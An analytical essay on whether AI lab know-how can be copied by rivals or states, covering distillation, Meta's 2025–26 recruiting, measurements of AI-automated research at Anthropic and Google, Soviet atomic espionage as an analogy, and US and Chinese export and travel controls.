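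A company effect of $\nu_j$ raises the score as much as multiplying the company's computing power by $10^{\nu_j/0.79}$. The table gives this multiple for some companies, compared with a group of small developers. The standard error measures the uncertainty in each estimate of $\nu_j$.

| Developer | $\nu_j$ | Standard error | Equivalent multiple of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
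| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

The estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are so uncertain that the true effects could be zero. Microsoft's effect is large and precisely estimated, but Microsoft was known in this period for small models trained partly on text written by OpenAI's models. Mertens and colleagues include the use of a teacher model in these effects, so some of what they measure is distillation.

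Distillation also distorts one of their most striking results. They report that the computing power needed to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, from $10^{23.1}$ calculations for an early Google model to $10^{21.4}$ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining it on 94 billion tokens to match the larger model's outputs. The retraining alone took $6 \times 4\text{ billion} \times 94\text{ billion}$, or about $10^{21.4}$, calculations. The 50-fold reduction therefore leaves out the computing power used to train the larger model.

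Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2, scored 30%, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computing power, which added 2.9 to the left-hand side of the equation. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's company effect and Meta's added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was also inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

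This comparison relies on an outsider's estimate of the computing power used for GPT-4.5. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, although learning to train them was probably the most important change in method during the period. When Mertens and colleagues included ten reasoning models, computing power explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Computing power and know-how are also harder to separate than the equation suggests. A lab that uses 5,000 times as much computing power needs know-how to keep the chips working together and the training stable, but the equation counts the result as an effect of computing power. If every large lab has learned the same trick, it counts as shared progress and not as any lab's private method. The study is good evidence that a large lab's private methods mattered much less than its computing power before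 reasoning models, but not that anyone with enough chips could have made GPT-4.5.

When two labs have similar numbers of chips, private methods can still determine which one leads. By the equation, if one lab scores 80%, a rival that is twice as efficient would score about 83.5% with the same computing power.

Labs may not understand their own methods well. Differences between individual models account for 47% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, compared with 14% for differences between companies. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing power 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th, after adjusting for company and date. Some of these models were built for purposes that MMLU-Pro does not test, but the spread is also consistent with labs being unable to repeat their best work reliably.

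### How quickly rivals reproduce a breakthrough

Rivals have sometimes reproduced a new method within months without being taught it. Academics in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington nearly matched AlphaFold 2 in seven months with their own program, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, they knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape directly from a set of related sequences, and roughly which kinds of network components it used. They did not know its exact design, measure of error or training techniques, which DeepMind published on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

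Epoch estimates that training RoseTTAFold took only about half as much computing power as training AlphaFold 2, so the missing details may explain only part of the difference in their scores. Baker's laboratory had also already worked on protein structure for decades and had come second to AlphaFold 2 in a 2020 contest for predicting the shapes of proteins.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, had a similar effect on language models. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch says several labs followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had the method working about two weeks after the announcement. Imitation was slower than these intervals suggest, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

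Rivals learn from an announcement like OpenAI's that something is possible, which is valuable even if they don't learn how to do it. Suppose Orrin can think of ten ways to make a model reason better. Testing each would cost $10 million, and a success would be worth $300 million. If Orrin sees only a 20% chance that any of the ten works, it should not start. It would expect to gain $60 million but spend $91 million, because it would probably test all ten without success.

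Then Halden releases a model that reasons well. If Orrin can now be sure that one of its ten ideas works, it should find the right one after 5.5 tests on average, at a cost of $55 million. If a former Halden employee reveals that the answer is one of three, the average cost falls to $20 million. Orrin would have learned from the release that the search is worth paying for, and from the employee where to look, but it would still not know how to carry out any of the ideas.

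A lab that knows a capability exists may still need a lot of trial and error to reproduce it. Outsiders thought that o1 might rely on step-by-step rewards or on a search method from computer Go. DeepSeek tried both without much success, which it could not have predicted just from knowing that o1 existed.

Baker's laboratory and DeepSeek developed enough tacit knowledge of their own to get results similar to the inventors', so it didn't matter much whether the inventors could have explained theirs. An inventor still loses its lead as quickly as if the rival had acquired its knowledge. The remaining lead is the time the rival needs to train a new model, which Epoch assumes is three months, and the leading lab also makes progress during that time.

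### Meta's hiring as a test

Kogut and Zander argued that hiring new workers alone does not change a firm's skills. Meta has come unusually close to testing this. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then began recruiting AI researchers, many of them from rival labs.

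The new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, as announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. The model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the larger of the two Llama 4 models released in 2025 had scored 18. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) concluded that Meta had essentially closed its gap to the frontier in a single release. On the ECI, Muse Spark scored 154 and the leading model scored 158, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index*.

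The table compares Meta's best available model with the leading one at several dates in 2026. Artificial Analysis changed its index during the year, so scores can be compared only within a row. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gives the original Muse Spark 43 points instead of 52. The September scores are from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the 12 October scores from Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*.

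| Date | Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 5 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| 27 October | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 8 or more |

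Muse Wonder Full did not get worse in the second half of October, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced a new version of its index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by a Google model with a score of 50. Meta may have tuned its models to the older public tests, or the new version may give more weight to subjects in which they are weaker. Muse Wonder Full still came first on one of the nine tests, GDP.pdf.

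On either version, Meta went from far behind to near the frontier within about a year of its hiring spree. Kogut and Zander's claim looks wrong if taken literally, but Meta changed much more than its staff. It describes a "ground-up overhaul" in which it rebuilt its software under new leadership and in a new organisation. Kogut and Zander would expect a firm's skills to change if it replaced its organising principles along with its people.

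Some recruits also brought working relationships with them. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google and then set up OpenAI's Zurich office before all three moved to Meta. Because they had already worked as a team, their success at Meta would not show that knowledge belongs to individuals rather than to the team.

Computing power is another possible explanation. Meta trained Muse Wonder at a data centre that draws on the order of a gigawatt of electricity, which few companies could match. But computing power can't be the whole explanation if LabIndex, an unsigned reference page, is right that Muse Spark reached the level of Llama 4 with a tenth of the computing power. Meta would have gained some of that efficiency without hiring anyone. Mertens and colleagues estimate shared progress that averages about 3.5-fold a year if spread evenly over the period they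 studied. That would leave roughly a three-fold improvement attributable to the recruits and the reorganisation.

The jump from 18 to 52 points also exaggerates what the recruits achieved, because Muse Spark is a reasoning model and the Llama 4 models were not. By mid-2025 DeepSeek had published a lot about how to train reasoning models, so Meta's existing engineers might have built one without the recruits. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, three points more than Muse Spark 1.2, although Moonshot had far less money than Meta to spend on recruits.

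The pace of the recovery fits only loosely with Kogut and Zander's idea that people need time to learn to work together. According to LabIndex, the rebuilding took nine months, and when Muse Spark came out, Meta acknowledged that it was still behind in coding and long agentic tasks. By October, Meta was presenting both as strengths. New colleagues may have needed that time to develop shared habits, but building software and training a large model would have taken months in any case.

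These explanations can't be separated, because no company had Meta's chips and new organisation but kept its old staff, and none hired the same people but changed nothing else. The case does show that a very rich company with experienced engineers can buy its way back to within a few months of the frontier, so know-how held by people is not a lasting barrier against such a rival. A company without Meta's data centres and engineers could not expect the same result from hiring the same people.

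The labs that lost people to Meta kept their know-how. OpenAI lost several researchers in the summer of 2025, and in late October 2026 it was still ahead of Meta on the new index. Hiring away Halden's engineers may therefore help Orrin catch up without slowing Halden down much, as long as enough of the people who worked with them stay.

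## Whether AI that does research carries the know-how with it

Halden's engineers can work for only one company at a time, but Orrin could run as many copies of a stolen model as its chips allowed. If Halden-4 can do part of the engineers' job, anyone who copies it also gets part of Halden's ability to make Halden-5. This is a serious objection to the view that know-how stays behind, because a model that helps to make the next model undermines the distinction between what a model does and what a firm can make.

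### How a researcher's judgement could get into the weights

Suppose an engineer at Halden can usually tell whether a faltering training run is worth rescuing but can't fully explain how. As long as the engineer watches the runs in person, this judgement leaves little record. If Halden gives the job to an agent (a model that works through a task by operating software), the engineer has to write instructions and correct the agent when it chooses badly. The engineer learns from the agent's mistakes what needs explaining, so the corrections are likely to capture much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. After a year, Halden has logs of thousands of cases that pair an expert's decision with the charts that prompted it, and it can train its next model on them.

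The engineer never has to state the rule. DeepSeek's small student models learned to check their own work from samples of text, without anyone describing the habit to them, and a model could learn to judge training runs the same way. It might not even need the engineer, since Halden could have it run thousands of small training experiments and use reinforcement learning to reward good results. The model might then develop a feel for experiments that nobody at Halden has.

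Research at a leading lab already leaves a large written record. To measure how much of its research AI was doing, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude analysed how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was. Classifying tasks is much easier than learning to do them, and the records would leave out anything researchers settled in conversation. But if a model can read these records, a lab can also train a model on them.

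The last step, from training data to weights, is less certain, because some of an agent's skill may depend on material outside the weights. Suppose Halden-4 plans each experiment using Halden's notes on past failures, which are stored as ordinary files. A thief who took only the weights would get an agent that plans well in general but lacks the record of what Halden has already tried. For this reason, Halden could keep its most valuable findings out of the training data and have the agent look them up instead.

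### How much research AI was doing by late 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no people needed). At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached level 5. These are the company's own figures, and its own model did the grading, but moderate grading errors would not explain such a large change over six months.

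Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on the model of that name, is more cautious. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and people remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

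The 88% figure can't show how much of the know-how still belongs to people, because it doesn't separate kinds of human contribution. Telling an agent which feature to build is very different from noticing that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing, and only the second would be hard for a rival to replace. The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, since one company counted code changes and the other counted research tasks.

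Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His account need not contradict the October report, because AI can help with many tasks without making the whole process much faster if a slow stage, such as waiting for chips, takes as long as before. An executive discussing the company's recent successes may also use looser standards than the team that writes its safety report.

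### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

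METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

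METR also found, more importantly for Orrin, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". A thief who took Anthropic's best model in October would therefore have obtained a very productive assistant but still needed people to direct it.

Earlier tests of agents on research tasks help to explain what these people contribute. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without access to the original code. The laser builders faced a similar task, and none of them got a laser working from written sources alone. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. People who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours. In *RE-Bench*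 (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems. The agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32.

Today's models are far stronger than the ones in these two tests, so the scores are of historical interest only. The design still matters, because in both tests someone else chose the goal and the scoring method. Even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could decide which paper was worth reproducing, or notice that a benchmark had stopped measuring anything useful. METR's estimate has the same limit, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

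### Where the extra speed comes from

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gain from better methods, so the two growth rates add up. Call them $g_C$ for computing power and $g_M$ for methods. If total growth doubles while computing power grows as before, the growth from methods has to rise by a factor of

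$$\frac{2(g_M+g_C)-g_C}{g_M}=2+\frac{g_C}{g_M}$$

This figure is 2.5 if computing power had been contributing half as much growth as methods, and 3 if it had been contributing as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of research labour and to the square root of computing power for experiments. If the chips available for experiments stay the same, research labour has to increase four- to nine-fold to make progress two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the necessary increase at around ten-fold by now, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

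Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring, no matter how many people it hired. If that's right, the models give a lab something it can't get by poaching staff, and a rival that copied the models would gain more than Meta did from its recruits.

How much more depends on whether AI caused the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have many more ideas will also buy more chips to test them. His calculation makes progress in methods proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour, whether human or AI, and $K$ is the computing power used for research. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up and chips for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 reduces AI's share to 44%. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute,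 because a company can spend more on experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, acknowledges that its weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could keep adding chips without paying more for each one. If extra chips were expensive or slow to arrive, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI would account for more of the speed-up. But the summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher as being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", which supports Tadepalli's general point. On his account, Orrin could get part of the speed-up by stealing the model, but it would have to buy the chips needed for the rest.

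### What the redaction reveals about know-how

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the reason for the redactions, which were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

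If Anthropic is right about the danger, a competitor could benefit from reading a few pages of figures. Such knowledge is codified and valuable, and only secrecy protects it. In Kogut and Zander's terms, it is mostly information rather than know-how. Orrin might learn from it which kinds of research were still producing results, much as the former Halden employee in the earlier example saved Orrin money by saying where to look.

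Anthropic may have had reasons for removing the material other than the one it stated. It was about to sell shares to the public, and figures on its bottlenecks and forecasts could have mattered to investors as well as rivals. METR saw the material and could disclose that Anthropic had removed it, but outsiders can't judge how much any of it would have helped another lab.

Even if the stated reason for the redaction is the full one, it can't show that most of a lab's valuable knowledge is codified. Anthropic could only redact what somebody had written down, and an engineer's feel for a failing run would never have been in the document, however valuable it was.

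There are also signs that the hidden evidence would have been hard to use. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about them. If people who had spent weeks with the data, or had produced it, could not agree on what it meant, a competitor would need considerable judgement to act on it. Orrin probably has that judgement, but a newcomer with the same pages might not know which figure was surprising.

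### Why a copied researcher is worth less to a poorer lab

A research agent needs chips both to run itself and to run its experiments. Epoch AI therefore expects automation to favour labs with more computing power, which can run more of the best research agents. In April 2026 it thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and could widen the capability gap between labs within a few years even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

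Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose Orrin has as many researchers as Halden, equally good, but only a tenth of its chips. While people do all the work, Orrin's methods improve at $0.1^{0.45}$, or about 35%, of Halden's pace. Now suppose Orrin steals Halden's research agent, and copies of it do nearly all the work at both companies. Each company's research labour then depends on its chips too, so Orrin's pace falls to $0.1^{0.55+0.45}$, or 10%, of Halden's. Orrin no longer benefits from having researchers as good as Halden's, but the theft still helps it, because it would be even slower if it relied on people while Halden used agents.

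This calculation ignores anything Orrin learns from Halden's releases, and rediscovering an idea usually takes fewer resources than discovering it. It also assumes that each company divides its chips between agents and experiments in the same proportion. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers, because an agent that anyone can copy makes skilled people less scarce but doesn't make chips cheaper.

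A lab can also keep its strongest model to itself or offer it only to selected customers, as Epoch AI points out, so that rivals can't train on its answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. So a rival restricted to Anthropic's public models has a weaker research assistant than Anthropic's own staff do. But a lab that holds a model back loses the revenue from selling it, and keeping the model's answers secret doesn't protect the lab if someone steals the weights.

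Research agents make Kogut and Zander's paradox of replication apply to a lab's know-how as well as its product. With a capable agent, Halden can add a thousand researchers in an afternoon by starting more copies, and a thief with enough chips can do the same. Kogut and Zander argued that a firm could escape the paradox by continually recombining its existing knowledge into new products, which rivals could not easily do without the same working relationships. An agent that could do this recombining would remove that protection. The agents of late 2026 still needed people to make the most important decisions, but an experienced rival like Orrin could use its own staff for that.

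## What states can copy, and by what means

A state can do everything Orrin can. It can also send spies, support a whole industry, restrict trade and stop people from leaving the country. The best-documented case of one state copying another's secret technology is the Soviet atomic bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons programmes to argue that designing the weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They thought that if design stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented, and a state that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them.

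### What espionage gave the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist on the British team at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet team, received the documents in the second half of 1945. He and his colleagues were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. They tested the copy four years later, in 1949, having taken slightly longer than the Americans took to develop the original.

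The documents allowed the Soviet team to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had, but Khariton said his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. Engineering caused most of the trouble. Fuchs had described the explosive charges, for example, but Soviet chemical engineers had to work out how to make them. Khariton had reason to stress his own team's work, but the four years the project took support his account.

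Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. The historian David Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), says that Kurchatov proposed promising lines of research in meetings without saying where they came from, and the physicists then investigated them independently. Their position was similar to Orrin's when a former Halden employee revealed which three of its ten ideas were worth testing.

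According to the Nuclear Museum, research suggests that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. If all the time saved came after 1945, the Soviet team would have needed four and a half to six years without spying, so spying shortened the work by roughly a tenth to a third.

### How much of the difficulty was tacit

The dates in the table come from MacKenzie's book.

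| Country | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3 | 7 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 4 | Stolen documents |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 5 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1960 | 5 | 8 | None known |
| China | 1964 | about 9 | 3 | Little |

Britain took as long as France to build an atomic bomb, although more than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and France had no such help. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them from repeating the American work. The British scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not taken part in everything at Los Alamos and didn't know how to make some of the parts. The British programme was also short of money and skilled staff, so we can't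 tell from this comparison how much their experience helped.

Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial task. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can therefore tell how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could draw on American stocks of this material and read the Los Alamos documents, but its first two bombs failed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, counts this as evidence that documents are not enough. However, Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried design, so its failures are weak evidence about copying. The first tests by foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the strongest version of the argument for tacit knowledge.

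Interviews with American weapons designers provide more direct evidence. The designers said that a new designer needs five years to become useful. One had tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design and found it impossible because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Many designers had an interest in saying this, since the need for practical experience was an argument against banning nuclear tests. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

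In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). But the exercise covered only design, not the manufacturing that gave Khariton's engineers so much trouble.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower and more expensive. This lack may matter most at the beginning. Three of the four countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. An AI lab that has already trained a large model may similarly need much less from a rival than a newcomer would.

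### Why weights are not like blueprints

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, which Khariton still had to build. A state that steals a model's weights has the finished model, which it can copy for almost nothing and run at once if it has enough chips.

His documents are more like a lab's training recipe, but even this comparison makes copying AI look harder than it is. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a description of American bomb production in which the documentation was never exact enough to ensure a faithful copy, and workers had to fill the gaps with skill. Much of a training recipe is code, which a computer carries out exactly. The thief might still struggle to adapt it to other machines or to fix a failing run, but would not have to learn a manual skill like machining a part from a drawing.

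The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for scarce materials. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or uranium, and model weights or training code are useless without chips. A shortage of fissile material or chips can delay even a state that fully understands the technology.

Language models also become outdated faster than early atomic bomb designs did. An American bomb design from 1945 was still well worth having in 1949, but a language model that took four years to copy would be far behind by the time it was ready.

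### Stealing weights or documents

A state that steals a model's weights avoids the barriers to making that model, but it still needs chips to run the copy and know-how to make a successor.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* described 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights and proposed five levels of security. The highest was meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND judged that securing weights against such attackers would take much more investment over the coming years. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that includes protecting frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The American government therefore still considered theft a serious danger two years after RAND's report, though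 the memorandum sets policy and doesn't measure how well labs protect their weights.

Under the same memorandum, companies may not disable or alter an AI system that the American military depends on unless the government approves. A state that relies on an API risks being cut off by the provider, and even the American government wanted protection against its own suppliers doing this. A foreign state with a stolen copy of a model has no supplier that could cut it off.

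Documents and code are more useful to a state that wants to build its own models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. From such material a rival can learn what the lab kept secret and skip some experiments. It leaves out whatever nobody wrote down, so it is most useful to a country whose engineers can already fill the gaps. Most countries have no team that can do this, but China has several.

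### Recruiting people

Recruits can bring knowledge that the documents omit. Dennis reports that Iran apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers to make specialised electronics. A state can offer recruits more than most employers can, including citizenship, a laboratory and orders from the government.

A recruit still knows only part of the work, as the British found after the war, and can't bring the rest of the organisation. Hiring worked quickly for Meta, which already had experienced engineers and huge data centres. A government with neither would have to acquire them first.

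### Supporting distillation

Distillation can work even when a lab keeps its methods secret, because the student model learns from the outputs of the lab's model. It doesn't provide the chips or the practice tasks for later training, and the lab can close the accounts used to collect those outputs or hide more of its model's reasoning.

A government has little need to query a foreign model itself, since it can encourage companies to learn distillation. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation and other kinds of training. The Reuters review that AsiaOne published in November found no Chinese government documents telling companies to distil American models. Beijing says it wants smaller, cheaper models for factories, which companies could make by distilling Chinese models.

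A state can also benefit when its companies copy each other, even if each company would usually rather keep its gains to itself. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an analysis in which capabilities extracted by a few Chinese labs spread to others through papers and open-weight models. If that is right, closing one company's accounts would not undo what other companies had already learned.

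### Buying or making chips

A state that copies a model still needs chips. With enough of them, it can run a stolen model for more people, generate more attempts for reinforcement learning and carry out its own experiments. It also needs the judgement to choose those experiments well. It can buy some of that judgement by hiring, but the rest comes from practice, which also uses chips.

A state that can't buy advanced chips has to make them, so it faces the problem of imitation again in another industry. A stolen chip design would leave it much closer to Khariton's position than stolen weights would, because the state would still have to manufacture the chip.

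### What governments are trying to protect

The American government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it said it would tighten those restrictions. Reuters notes that distillation could make them less effective, because Chinese developers can draw on capabilities that American companies used their own chips to create. Officials evidently believe that a shortage of chips still slows China down, since there would be little point in tightening the controls if they thought distillation could replace chips altogether.

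Their statements on distillation are less consistent. In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese entities of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He also wrote that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He argued too that those abilities might not last as American labs became better at detecting distillation.

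By September, US officials were attaching more importance to distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation core to China's AI strategy, according to Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026).

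Besides the four labs that Anthropic had accused, the agencies named StepFun and Zhipu. Zhipu's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that a lab can do well without distilling. But an accusation doesn't show how much a company gained from distilling. Although Just Security favours sanctions, it acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one lab. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would require the government to investigate distillation, publish a list of the companies responsible and consider penalties.

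China's measures focus more on people. In May 2026, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that some AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The government had also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). In September, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (Monitor, a Slovenian magazine, 2026) reported that the restrictions now covered experts' spouses and children.

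Broader rules that took effect on 15 September allow the government to stop people from leaving if they break technology trade rules in ways that endanger "industrial or technological security". A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that officials could define such offences vaguely, and that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how broadly the rules apply.

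These restrictions suggest that Beijing thinks valuable knowledge travels with people, but they are not evidence that the knowledge is tacit. A researcher who moves to California takes both judgement gained through practice and secrets that could be written on a page, and a travel ban stops the researcher from taking either. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes the earlier bans partly to fear that Western companies were poaching engineers. The bans may also discourage researchers abroad from returning, since China might not let them leave again.

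On 16 October China published a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state media outlet Global Times. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents used in defence or critical infrastructure. The list also includes methods for designing advanced AI chips.

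The draft does not restrict most ordinary copying. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an API. Technology that developers have already made public is exempt. A foreign company could therefore still download Kimi K3 or train a student model on a Chinese model's answers. Beijing may think that weights and outputs reveal little that matters. It may also want foreigners to use Chinese models and be willing to accept some copying as a result.

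The American measures therefore concentrate on chips, outputs and finished models, while the Chinese measures concentrate on researchers and on technology that Chinese labs have not published. This is partly because the two countries have different things to lose. The leading American models are closed, so outsiders can learn from them only through their outputs, while the best Chinese models are already free to download. Lobbying and diplomacy also shape these policies, so the policies are weaker evidence of what makes AI capabilities hard to copy than an experiment or a careful comparison of costs would be.

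### Theft or ordinary practice

At the Chengdu talks in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft, while the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. Both sides accept distillation itself, since the American agencies' advisory calls it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research".

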